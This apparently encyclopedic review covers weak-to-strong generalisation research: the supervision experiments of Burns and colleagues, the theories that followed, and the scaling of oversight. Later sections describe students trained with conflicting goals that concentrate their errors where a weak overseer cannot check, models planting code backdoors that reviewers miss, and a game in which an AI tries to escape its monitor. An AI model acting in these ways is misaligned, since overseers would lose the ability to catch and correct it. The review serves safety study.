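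Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different mistakes, and PGR varied widely between them. When the mistakes were random, the student could not predict them, and with enough data it learned the task and became far more accurate than its labels. When the researchers built a supervisor whose answers the student could reproduce exactly, the student hardly improved on it. Human errors are unlikely to be random. If reviewers consistently overlook one type of security flaw, a student trained on their verdicts can learn to overlook it too.

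Another test used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its answers. On a selection of language tasks, a probe trained on true labels scored 72% on the original large model. After the large model had been fine-tuned on weak labels, the same kind of probe scored 78%, close to the 82% the model itself reached when fine-tuned on true labels. Training on faulty labels had made the correct answer easier to read from the model's internal activity. This supports the idea that a weak overseer only has to draw out what a strong model has already learned, although training the probe required true labels.

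### The auxiliary confidence loss

The most successful remedy lets the student overrule its supervisor. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy between the student's prediction and the weak label. Cross-entropy, written CE, is the logarithmic penalty used in pretraining, extended to labels that are probabilities, and it is lowest when prediction and label match. The new method adds a second term, which rewards the student for being confident in its own answer:

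L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x)).

Here f(x) is the probability that the student gives to "yes" on question x, and f_w(x) is the supervisor's probability. The term f̂(x) is the student's answer rounded to 1 if f(x) is above a threshold and to 0 otherwise. The weight α sets how much this rounded answer counts. It starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest.

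The formula is equivalent to training the student on a weighted average of the two models' predictions, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂(x). Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.8, and the threshold is 0.5. Ordinary fine-tuning pulls the student down towards 0.3. The student's 0.8 is above the threshold, so it counts as 1, and with α at 0.75 the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Training then keeps the student's answer at "yes" and slightly raises its probability. Because α starts at zero, the student first learns the task from the supervisor, and its own predictions affect the target only later.

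With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-4 typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 when a GPT-2-level model supervised it this way. On some datasets, a supervisor with around 60% accuracy produced a student with almost 90%. The students also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, which was the aim of the method.

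The method made smaller students slightly worse, and it did not help reward models. By Izmailov's count, it lowered performance on two or three of the 22 datasets, mostly ones where larger models did not reliably do better even with true labels. Setting its threshold also requires knowing roughly what share of the answers should be "yes", which was half in these balanced datasets. That is practical for questions with a few possible answers, but not for tasks such as writing an essay or a program.

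A more fundamental limit for alignment is that the second term strengthens whatever the student already leans towards, right or wrong. When a stronger model disagrees with a weaker one on a factual question, the stronger model is usually more likely to be right. On a question about what people want, the two might disagree because the student has different aims, and the formula does not distinguish between the two cases. An audience member raised this worry at the 2024 talk. Burns answered that the purpose was less to pass alignment from one model to another than to communicate the desired behaviour to a model that already understands it. That answer works only if the strong model has no aims of its own that conflict with the request.

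### Training through intermediate models

The second remedy, bootstrapping, replaces one large jump in model size with several small ones. A small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels new data for the next, and so on up to the largest. This is the simplest form of the chain in recursive self-improvement, and researchers had discussed it for years without testing it. Burns and colleagues placed two intermediate models between the first supervisor and the final student, and used 50,000 new puzzles for each step.

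On chess, accuracy levelled off as students grew when the weak model trained them directly, but it kept rising when the training passed through a chain of intermediate models. Early experiments found only small gains on the language tasks and none on reward modelling.

Whether a chain helps depends on how PGR changes with the size of the step. In a made-up example, a supervisor scores 20% and three larger models have ceilings of 40%, 60% and 80%. If one big jump recovers only 10% of the gap, the largest model ends at 26%. If each small step recovers 50%, the models reach 30%, 45% and 62.5%. Chess resembled this case, with high PGR for small gaps and low PGR for large ones. But if the big jump recovers 50% and each small step only 25%, the largest model reaches 50% with the jump and about 45% with the chain. On the language tasks and reward modelling, PGR was as high or higher for large gaps,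 so the researchers were not surprised that extra steps helped little. They thought simple bootstrapping would not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

### Unsupervised fine-tuning

Only the third remedy noticeably improved reward models. Before training the student on weak preferences, the researchers trained it to predict the text of the conversations, including both good and bad replies, without telling it which replies people had preferred. They did this to make the relevant concepts more prominent in the model. Earlier research had found that a model trained only to predict the text of online reviews learns to represent whether a review is positive, without any labels.

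Extra training raised PGR on reward modelling by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the researchers gave the ceiling model the same training. When they also used the true labels to choose when to stop training, PGR reached 30 to 40%, comparable with the other tasks. A real weak overseer would not have those labels. The extra training may also have helped partly because people or stronger models had written some of the replies, so the student could learn from them what good answers look like. Two months after the paper came out, Izmailov said the team was still looking for a satisfactory solution for reward models.

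Many other ideas failed altogether, including limiting how far the weights could move, adding random noise to the labels, and rephrasing the questions to see whether the student stayed consistent. Discarding all but the supervisor's most confident labels helped when label accuracy was very low, at about 60%, but no longer helped by the time it reached 70 to 80%.

### Where the analogy breaks down

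Burns and colleagues named two main differences between their experiment and people supervising superhuman AI. Both could make their results too optimistic.

The first concerns imitation. Language models learn from so much human writing that a future model will probably be very good at predicting what a human judge would say, mistakes included. The students in the experiment had no comparable practice at predicting small models' answers. The researchers tested an extreme case by including the supervisor's answer in the text of every question, so that the student could copy it. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, although the latter result varied widely between tasks. If superhuman models can copy human judgements that easily, most of the gains in the paper could disappear.

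The experiment is closer to the real case in recursive self-improvement, where the supervisor may actually be a weaker model. But a successor trained on a lot of its predecessor's writing could become good at predicting the predecessor's mistakes too.

The second difference is that the students had probably already seen the tasks in pretraining, where the data contained human discussions of similar questions and almost certainly science questions much like those in one of the test sets. There would be no such human examples of a superhuman ability, so it may be harder to bring out. To test how much this mattered, the researchers used strong models pretrained on images alone, without labels. The supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 58%. A stronger one reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR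 of 42%. Weak supervision can therefore bring out knowledge that a model never saw anyone demonstrate, at least for recognising everyday objects.

The experiment was also simpler than real oversight because most tasks had short answers, which the models had to give without first reasoning in writing. The most important simplification may be that the experiment had an answer key. PGR requires a ceiling, which requires true labels, so nobody could calculate it for a task that people can't judge. When a listener at the preview talk asked how anyone would then know that the student had generalised as intended, Burns suggested measuring how far the labels determine the answer. One could, for instance, train several students on the same labels and distrust them if they disagree on new cases. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since they might all have made the same mistake.

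### Russell's doubts

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, raised doubts earlier in 2023 that apply to this approach, though he was not commenting on the paper. In a World Economic Forum podcast, he compared reinforcement learning from human feedback to saying "Bad Dog" whenever a model misbehaves and hoping that it improves. OpenAI had reported that a new model misbehaved 29% less often than the previous one. Russell replied that it still misbehaved, and that nobody would accept this from the operator of a nuclear power station. A higher PGR does not answer his objection, because it means fewer errors but does not show which ones remain.

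In the *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, submitted to a US Senate forum eight days before OpenAI released its paper, Russell argued that models trained to imitate people may acquire human-like objectives, and that nobody can tell what these are or when the models might act on them. The plan of Burns and colleagues instead relies on future pretrained models being highly intelligent but having no long-term goals, and therefore no reason to deceive the people who fine-tune them. The experiments can't show which view is right, because a model with hidden aims could be just as accurate on chess puzzles or film reviews.

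Russell wanted developers to prove to regulators that a system is safe before releasing it, starting with specific dangers such as a system copying itself onto other computers. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that he later said safe, aligned AI was possible but would not come without regulation. He was more pessimistic in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* (2026), as the title indicates. He spoke after OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests found it deceptive and otherwise misaligned.

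### Combining weak-to-strong generalisation with scalable oversight

Jan Leike, a co-author of the OpenAI paper, did not expect the method to work alone. His post *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* describes two approaches to the same problem. Scalable oversight improves the supervision, for example by giving human judges an AI assistant that points out flaws. Weak-to-strong generalisation leaves the supervision as it is and tries to make the strong model generalise better from it.

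The gains can add up. Suppose people judge 60% of answers correctly on their own and 75% with an assistant, and the strong model's ceiling is 95%. At a PGR of 0.5, training on the unaided judgements gives a student that scores 77.5%, and training on the assisted ones gives 85%. Leike listed several combinations of this kind. People could judge debates between two models, and a strong model could learn to extend their verdicts to new debates. People could also break a task into parts that can't be divided further, and use a reward model trained by weak-to-strong methods to judge those parts. Alternatively, developers could train a model with one of the two methods and check it with the other.

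Leike preferred such checks to relying on generalisation alone, which he called a "leap of faith" on tasks that nobody can evaluate. A superhuman model would probably recognise those tasks too, and they would be a natural place to turn against its overseers if it meant to. He proposed testing whether a model's claims are consistent with one another. Its answer to a question should match its answer when the question is reworded, its answers to the component parts, the answers of copies trained on human labels, and whatever researchers can read from its internal workings. A model that passes every test is either truthful or "an incredibly consistent liar", and each new test means that a liar must be more capable to pass. The argument works less well for honest mistakes, because a false belief that a model and its copies share could pass most of these tests without any effort at concealment.

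Leike also estimated the gap the methods had to cover. The aim was to align models up to about four orders of magnitude beyond human level in pretraining compute, or about 10,000 times as much. He guessed that simple weak-to-strong training might cover one order of magnitude, and that one or two more might come from the fact that judging work is easier than doing it. Scalable oversight would have to cover the remaining one or two. Leike called the total a rough guess with large error bars. One reason for the uncertainty is that models have uneven skills. By the time a model outperforms human researchers at everything relevant to alignment, it will be far ahead of them at many of those things, so the gap could be wider than four orders of magnitude.

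The methods did not extend to superintelligence, which Leike put at more than ten orders of magnitude beyond human level. The plan was to align a moderately superhuman model well enough that it could do alignment research, and have it work out how to align its successors. People would then directly supervise only the first step. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* later tested whether language models could do such research by giving them the problem of weak-to-strong supervision.

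## 2024 to 2026: why a student can beat its teacher, and when it does not

Burns and colleagues showed that a strong student can do better than the weak labels it learns from, but they could not predict by how much. Perfect training on unlimited data should produce a student that copies its teacher exactly. From 2024, researchers proposed several reasons why real students do not copy their teachers exactly, and why this can make them more accurate. Each explanation holds only under certain conditions, which helps explain the failures in other experiments.

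### Misfit

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied tasks in which the answer is a number, such as how readily a molecule dissolves in water. They measured error as the average squared difference between prediction and truth. The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's after the student has learned from the teacher's labels. Under certain assumptions,

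student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit between student and teacher is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18. For a given teacher error, a larger misfit lowers this limit.

The proof is geometric and treats every possible predictor as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between their predictions. The predictors that the student could become form a region that contains the truth but usually not the teacher. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest the teacher. If the region is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes, the lines from that point to the teacher and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. At exactly 90 degrees, Pythagoras' theorem gives 0.30 = 0.18 + 0.12. At a wider angle, the student is even closer to the truth.

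The theorem needs four assumptions:

1. The student can represent the truth exactly, a condition called realizability.
2. The student's possible predictors form a convex set. This holds if training adjusts only the last, linear layer of a network, but it need not hold if training adjusts every layer.
3. Training finds the best possible match to the teacher on all data, not only on a finite sample.
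4. The error is a squared difference.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification with cross-entropy loss. Charikar and colleagues relaxed the first and third assumptions themselves, which added error terms that shrink as the student becomes more expressive and the amount of data grows.

Those terms mattered in a test on how readily molecules dissolve in fats, in which the researchers trained one student from each of eight teachers. For the best student, the teacher's error minus the misfit was 0.90, but the student's true error was 1.07, so the simple inequality failed. It still helped in choosing between students, because the student with the lowest predicted error also had the lowest true error. Using it this way requires some true labels to measure the teacher's error.

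Misfit can be computed from the two models' answers without true labels, but without realizability it doesn't show how much the student has gained. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) constructs two cases with the same teacher, the same student and a misfit of 1. Only the truth differs, and the student cannot fully represent it in either case. In the first case, the teacher's error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, so the student is worse than its teacher. In the second, the teacher's error is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25, so the student is better. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two cases.

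Disagreeing with the teacher does not always make the student more accurate. When Charikar and colleagues had the better network teach the worse one, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student had lost. They also found that a small network could be the "strong" one, because with very little pretraining data it learned a better representation than a large network did. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) criticises earlier misfit analyses for assuming realizability without explaining why a larger student is usually necessary.

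### Mistakes that are hard to copy

Misfit measures how much of the teacher's error the student does not copy, but not which mistakes it avoids. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) argues that a student corrects a teacher's mistake when copying it would force the student to make others.

In their example, a crude teacher labels a review positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can match every label by putting all its weight on those two words, and learn nothing more. A student that starts from a pretrained model's representation of whole sentences can correct some of the labels and also judge reviews that contain neither word.

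Suppose the teacher labels "an incredible waste of two hours" as positive, but correctly labels ten reviews with almost the same meaning, such as "a horrible waste of an evening", as negative. If the student gives similar sentences the same label, training favours labelling all eleven negative, because that disagrees with the teacher only once, while labelling them all positive disagrees ten times.

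This requires that the wrongly labelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours, a property called expansion, and that the student usually give neighbours the same label, a form of robustness. The paper proves that researchers can in principle check expansion on a finite set of data. If the teacher instead misreads every sarcastic review, the neighbours of a mislabelled review are also mislabelled, and the student can copy all the wrong labels while still giving neighbours the same label. This fits the finding by Burns and colleagues that students correct random errors much more easily than predictable ones.

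A student must also be able to learn patterns that the teacher can't use. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, argue that it learns them from examples that contain both an easy and a hard pattern. For example, a weak model might recognise fraudulent emails by their bad spelling, while a strong one could also learn to recognise forged sender addresses. When a badly spelled email has a forged address, the weak model labels it correctly because of the spelling. The strong model can learn from such emails that forged addresses indicate fraud, and then use the addresses to catch fraudulent emails that have no spelling mistakes.

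Emails with a forged address and good spelling teach the student little about forged addresses, because the weak model labels them unreliably. If only 300 of 10,000 emails contain both patterns, the student has about 300 useful examples of forged addresses. In a simulation with very few examples containing both patterns, the student struggled with the hard pattern and could do worse on the easy one. With more of these examples, it improved sharply and eventually approached the accuracy of a model trained on true labels.

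Shin and colleagues therefore recommend looking for better data instead of better training methods. They first set aside the examples on which the weak model has low confidence, as these probably contain only the hard pattern. From the rest, they pick out as overlaps the examples whose internal representations resemble those of the examples set aside. They can then estimate which of several data sources has the most overlaps and draw more data from it. But a successor may have abilities for which its predecessor has no easy cue, and there would be no overlaps for those abilities.

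*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies how a small neural network, the student, learns from data of this kind. In an image of a dog, for example, the face could be an easy pattern and the tail a hard one. The weak teacher does no better than chance on images that contain only the hard pattern. With plenty of data, the student's error fell almost to zero while its predictions still differed from many of the teacher's labels. When training continued until the student matched every label, its error rose almost to the teacher's. This may be why early stopping helped in the experiments of Burns and colleagues. With scarce data, the student also memorised irrelevant details, and the harm this did depended on the number of examples.

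### What pretraining contributes

All these explanations assume that the student can already represent something useful. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how it might acquire this ability in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They model a concept as a direction in *d*-dimensional space that the student has to find. A random starting direction has a correlation of only about 1/√*d* with the right one, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. For a class of difficult concepts, a student that starts from a random direction and trains on an amount of data proportional to *d* makes essentially no progress, even with true labels.

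In the model, pretraining finds the direction along which unlabelled data vary most. If this is close enough to the right direction, the student starts in a region where weak labels help. There, the pull towards the truth is at least

μD² − φD,

where D is the student's distance from the truth, μ is the strength of the true signal and φ is the most that the teacher's bias can distort it. The expression is positive as long as D is greater than φ/μ. If μ is 0.5 and φ is 0.1, the weak labels pull the student towards the truth until it is about 0.2 away, and after that the teacher's bias may cancel the signal. Better pretraining can bring the student into the helpful region, but the teacher's bias still limits how far it gets.

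The proof guarantees only a narrow region, between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees around the right direction in the three cases the researchers calculated, but in simulations the region extended to about 50 degrees. They tested hundreds of checkpoints, copies saved at different stages of pretraining, from two families of open language models, Pythia and OLMo. Early checkpoints failed to beat their teachers, and later ones succeeded after a fairly abrupt transition. Success correlated with how clearly concepts appeared as straight-line directions in the model's internal activity, but this does not establish a cause. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that students can beat their teachers without pretraining in some simpler settings, so their claim is mainly about large language models.

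*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) models the weak labels as drawing out one feature the student learned in pretraining while leaving its other features intact. The student therefore learns the teacher's speciality and keeps abilities the teacher never had. Burns and colleagues found only one remedy that noticeably helped their reward models, which was to train the student on relevant text before showing it any weak labels. Under the same model, this training would help by focusing the student on the right task, so that less would depend on the weak labels.

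### When more labels hurt

If a student gains by copying its teacher imperfectly, more labels from the teacher can remove the gain. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows this in a setting where the student has no other advantage. The teacher and student are linear models of the same size, and both train until they fit their data exactly.

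Suppose each model has 1,000 adjustable numbers and the teacher labels 300 examples. Those examples can fix the student in only 300 independent directions, too few to reproduce the whole teacher. If the part the student learns contains enough of the teacher's signal and little of its noise, the student does better than the teacher. With too few labels, it misses too much of the signal. As the number of labels approaches 1,000, the student becomes a copy of the teacher and loses its advantage. Depending on the noise and the structure of the data, the student can beat the teacher over one range of label counts or two separate ranges.

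The result changes with a larger student, because its number of features can also limit what it copies. Whichever is scarcer, labels or features, filters out the teacher's errors. If features are scarcer, extra labels only help, so a developer can't conclude that fewer labels are better without knowing which limit applies. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which extra labels eventually reduced the student's advantage towards zero, even when the student was far more capable than its teacher.

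### Unfamiliar data and misleading cues

Most of these theories and early experiments assume that the teacher labels the same kind of data it learned from. A teacher labeling a different kind of data may make new mistakes, as a radiologist might after moving to a hospital with a different scanner. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) tested what a student learns from such a teacher.

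The researchers used AlexNet, the image classifier from the experiments of Burns and colleagues, as the teacher and a much stronger image model as the student. On ordinary photographs, the teacher scored 54.9%, the student 66.8% and the ceiling model 74.5%. The researchers then had the teacher, which had learned from clean photographs, label corrupted ones for the student. The student did worse than the teacher on 11 of 19 types of corruption.

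Naturally occurring shifts were also difficult. The tests used wildlife photographs from new camera locations, tissue images from a new hospital and satellite images from a different period.

| Data | Teacher | Student | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% |
| Hospital tissue | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% |

In all three cases, the student could have done far better with true labels. Under the expansion account, this may be because the teacher's mistakes on unfamiliar data cover whole regions of similar images, leaving few correctly labelled neighbours from which the student could learn to correct them.

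A teacher can also learn a misleading cue. Most photographs of cows show pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts, so a classifier may learn to rely on the background. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies how the share of exceptions, such as cows in deserts, affects the student. In the paper's model, the student always beats the teacher if this share is the same in the teacher's and the student's training data and the teacher supplies enough labels. If the shares differ, the student's advantage tends to shrink as the square of the difference grows, and it may disappear even with unlimited labels.

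Suppose 5% of the teacher's training examples are exceptions. If 15% of the student's are, the squared difference between the two shares is 0.01. If 45% are, it is 0.16. In ordinary training, adding exceptions is a sensible way to stop a model from relying on the background. Here it can backfire, because the teacher has to label the added exceptions after seeing very few itself. Experiments on real images showed the same pattern.

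Liu and colleagues partly repaired the damage by retraining the student on only the examples it was most confident about, using a loss function that is less sensitive to wrong labels. This consistently improved results across ten teacher-student pairs, and nobody had to mark which images were exceptions. The method works only when the student's confidence is a better guide than the teacher's labels.

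### Wide capability gaps

A student may learn little from a very weak teacher. On an image benchmark from OpenAI, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that students recovered much of the gap between the teacher's performance and their own ceiling of 74% when that gap was small, but little of it when the gap was large. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) likewise reports larger gains when the teacher and student are closer in ability.

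Results on language tasks are less uniform. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained the same 14-billion-parameter student with two teachers, the old GPT-2 and a more capable 1.8-billion-parameter model. The tasks were yes-or-no versions of science questions (SciQ), reading comprehension (BoolQ) and common-sense reasoning about stories (CosmosQA).

| Task | GPT-2 | Its student | PGR | 1.8B teacher | Its student | PGR | Ceiling |
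|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 64.7% | 77.9% | 46% | 83.8% | 88.1% | 45% | 93.4% |
| BoolQ | 64.9% | 65.9% | 4% | 78.9% | 80.9% | 18% | 89.9% |
| CosmosQA | 67.2% | 72.0% | 21% | 79.1% | 81.4% | 21% | 89.7% |

The performance gap recovered (PGR) was almost the same for both teachers on two of the three tasks. But the student was 9 to 15 percentage points less accurate with the weaker teacher, because recovering the same share of a wider gap leaves a larger shortfall.

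The effect of the auxiliary confidence loss, the most successful remedy of 2023, also depended on the teacher. The method reinforces a student's answers whether they are right or wrong. On BoolQ, it raised the student's accuracy from 80.9% to 82.5% with the better teacher, but with GPT-2 as teacher, the student's accuracy fell from 65.9% to 62.2%, below GPT-2's own accuracy.

### Choosing whom to believe

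Several weak teachers may together provide more information than any one of them alone. Jeon and colleagues developed RAVEN, a method that learns how much weight to give each teacher. The student trains on a weighted average of the teachers' predictions, and training alternates between updating the student and updating the weights. This could reduce the training error just by shifting weight to whichever teacher already agrees with the student. To prevent this, RAVEN starts with examples on which all the teachers agree, weights the teachers equally at first, and adjusts the weights only later.

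With three teachers, RAVEN raised average accuracy on the wildlife, hospital and satellite images from 46.8% to 51.5%. The researchers report a PGR 55% higher than the best alternative's, but it was still only about 16%. More strikingly, the student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate teacher without seeing any true labels. In most of these tests, however, the teachers differed only in their random seeds, and the researchers doubt that this captures the diversity of human experts. If teachers share a mistake, they will also agree on it, so it will end up in the examples RAVEN uses first.

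Li and Cai prove a general version of this problem. Comparing teachers shows how their errors differ but not the error they all share, and the shared error can change which weights are best. The more accurate teacher can also be the worse choice. Suppose teacher A has an error of 5, of which the student can reproduce only 1, and teacher B has an error of 3, all of which the student can reproduce. B is more accurate, but A is the better teacher because the student inherits an error of 1 from A and 3 from B.

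A small set of true labels can be enough to choose among teachers, because comparing four teachers involves at most three unknown quantities, however large the student is. The proof applies to students whose predictions depend linearly on their labels, and a language model's predictions do not when training adjusts all its weights. Jeon and colleagues found that more accurate teachers usually produced better students, so the reverse may be uncommon in practice.

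A student can also ignore its teacher's labels on questions it can already answer. In the method of Lang, Huang and Li, a classifier estimates the probability that the student can answer a question correctly. Above 80%, the student learns from its own answer. Below that, it learns from the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. With GPT-2 as teacher, this raised accuracy from 77.9% to 83.3% on SciQ, from 65.9% to 68.6% on BoolQ and from 72.0% to 75.1% on CosmosQA. The BoolQ result is still 21 points below the ceiling. To train the classifier, the researchers needed other questions with true answers to check when the student was right. They found that the classifier also worked on different subjects and difficulties, but there would be no true answers to train it on for tasks that only a superhuman model can do.

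*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* instead tries to get cleaner examples from a single teacher. It compares the teacher before and after alignment training and favours words that the training made more likely. Suppose one candidate for the next word has a probability of 40% both before and after, while another has risen from 10% to 30%. Ordinary generation favours the first, but the contrastive method can favour the second because its rise suggests that the teacher learned to prefer it in alignment training. Students trained on these examples did better than those trained on the teacher's ordinary outputs. But the comparison cannot separate good changes from bad ones, so if alignment training taught the teacher to flatter people, the method would favour flattery too.

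### Students that behave well where the teacher can check

These theories and repairs mostly treat the teacher's mistakes as roughly accidental and assume that the student is trying to learn the task. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) makes the assumption about the teacher explicit. In its model, a weak teacher's outputs are corrupted versions of the right concept, which the student has to recover. If this is correct, the teacher can convey what the task is and the student can use its own skill to do it.

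The same labels can fit more than one intention. Suppose a teacher recognises 80 of 100 harmful replies and labels the other 20 harmless. A student that learns to avoid harm agrees with the teacher on only the 80, while one that learns to avoid whatever the teacher recognises as harm agrees on all 100. Training on these labels alone favours the second student, even though both know which replies are harmful. On a chess puzzle, the student's knowledge of the right move can override a bad label, but knowing what people want is not enough, because the student also has to act on it.

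Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) looked for misbehaviour of this kind in *Super(ficial)-alignment*. A weak model taught a strong one to prefer harmless replies, while a second training signal rewarded either harmful choices or, more realistically, helpfulness, which sometimes conflicts with harmlessness. The researchers compared each student with one taught only harmlessness, and collected the cases in which the second signal had turned a right answer into a wrong one. Their deception score is the share of these cases that the strong model could judge confidently and the weak model could not.

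The models ranged from small versions of GPT-2 to a LLaMA model with 70 billion parameters. Scores in the first set of experiments were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 with the weakest teacher. They were higher for more capable students and lower for more capable teachers. The pattern held when the student saw which reply the teacher preferred but not how sure the teacher was. Most of the students, including some with conflicting goals, still judged harmlessness more accurately than their teachers. A student can therefore have a good PGR and still make most of its mistakes where its teacher would not notice them.

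The word "deception" suggests more than the experiment establishes. A positive score does not by itself show that the student targeted its teacher's blind spots. If 30% of the examples were ones that only the strong model could judge, errors spread at random would also give a score of about 0.3. Yang and colleagues respond that the score grew faster than the share of such examples, and conclude that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive. A simpler possible explanation is that where the teacher is unsure, its labels are weaker or more often wrong, so they train the student less strongly to stay harmless, and any competing signal changes the student's answers there first. This could produce the same pattern even if the student cannot tell what its teacher knows.

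The researchers also trained the conflicting goal into the student, so the study cannot show whether such a goal would arise by itself. When they removed that goal, the students still made more errors of this kind as the gap widened, but the researchers acknowledge that these errors could come from the teacher's wrong labels.

The result is worrying for an overseer whether or not the student errs deliberately, because the errors are concentrated where the overseer is least likely to find them. If a student did deliberately behave differently where its teacher could not check, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan's argument would not apply to it either. Their argument assumes that the student treats similar cases alike, but this student would treat them differently depending on whether the teacher could judge them. Remedies that give more weight to the student's confident answers could make matters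 worse, since those answers would include the ones it had chosen to get wrong.

Yang and colleagues tried two fixes. Training only on correct labels that the teacher was confident about did not reduce the deception score. Passing the supervision through a model of intermediate ability consistently reduced the score, perhaps because that model could judge some cases that the original teacher could not, but much of the problem remained. Calculating the score required true labels and a measure of what each model knew, neither of which a weak overseer would have.

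## 2025: how oversight depends on the gap in ability

In April 2025, Engels and colleagues measured how an overseer's chance of stopping a model working against it depends on the abilities of both. They had language models play games against one another, scored each model as an overseer and as an opponent, and used the scores to estimate how large a gap in ability a chain of overseers could cover. Their theory covers only overseers weaker than their targets, but the scores can also be used for stronger overseers.

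### One scale for both directions

The researchers call the overseer the Guard and its opponent the Houdini. They rated both with Elo scores, a system from chess in which the difference between two players' scores gives each one's chance of winning. If the Guard's score is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard is expected to win with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

With equal scores, p is 50%. If the Guard is 400 points behind, the exponent is 1 and p is 1/11, or about 9%. If it is 400 points ahead, the exponent is −1 and p is 1/1.1, or about 91%. A lead of 800 points raises p to 99%, so the second 400 points add much less to p than the first.

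Each model played every other in both roles, and the researchers chose the scores that best fit the results. Each model got two scores per game, one for each role, because skill at finding a hidden fault in a program may differ from skill at hiding one. The researchers measured general ability with a third score from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply.

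### Two plateaus

General ability improves a model's play only within a certain range. Below the range, the model is too weak to play the game at all, and above it, the model has already mastered the game. Engels and colleagues assume that within the range, the game score rises linearly with general ability. If the slope is 0.5, every 100 points of general ability add 50 points to the game score.

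The researchers tested this pattern on a counting game. Two players take turns counting upward, each saying the next one to four numbers, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by saying "1" and then ending each turn on 6, 11, 16 and 21. Models wrote programs to play the game, and the researchers ran these programs against each other. The weakest models all did badly. Scores then rose with general ability and levelled off once models had found the winning strategy. Scores tracked general ability less closely among the weaker models, perhaps because Chatbot Arena votes partly reflect which replies people like.

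### The four games

The main experiments used up to 15 models, from a small version of Llama 3.2 to a version of GPT-4o, in games meant to resemble real oversight.

In Mafia, a party game, five villagers act as Guards and one secret member of the Mafia is the Houdini. Each night the Mafia player eliminates a villager, and each day the survivors discuss whom they suspect and vote to eliminate a player. The villagers win if they vote out the Mafia player before it has eliminated too many of them.

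In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, called the Guard, has to use the transcript to pick the correct answer. The main results use TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions.

In Backdoor Code, the Houdini tries to change a working program so that it gives a wrong result on one particular input but still passes its ordinary tests. The Houdini wins if it does this without the Guard judging the code suspicious. The researchers remove all comments from the code, ask the Guard for a verdict five times and take the majority.

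Wargames is a role-playing game about a fictional AI company. The Houdini plays an AI that wants to escape, and the Guard plays the system that monitors it. In each of five simulated months, both submit five actions to a narrator, played by Gemini 2.0 Flash, which decides what happens. At the end, the narrator rules on whether the AI escaped.

The fitted lines differ greatly between the games:

| Game | Guard's score as its general ability rises | Houdini's score as its general ability rises |
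|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises, more steeply than the Houdini's | Rises |
| Debate | Rises | Stays flat |
| Backdoor Code | Rises only slightly | Rises steeply |
| Wargames | Rises | Stays mostly flat |

Backdoor Code looks the most worrying, because added capability helps attackers more than reviewers. But the reviewers started with a large advantage, and even the strongest attackers won little more than half their games against the weakest reviewers. Stronger attackers won more often mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to fool the reviewer than those from weaker attackers.

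### What an overseer gains by being stronger

Engels and colleagues exclude overseers stronger than their targets from the theory, arguing that a trusted model of that kind makes oversight unnecessary. Christiano's informed oversight problem gives reason to doubt this, since a smarter overseer can still lack information that the weaker agent has. The games did include stronger overseers, because every model played every other in both roles, but the researchers did not analyse those pairings separately. What follows is therefore an interpretation of their model, not a result they tested.

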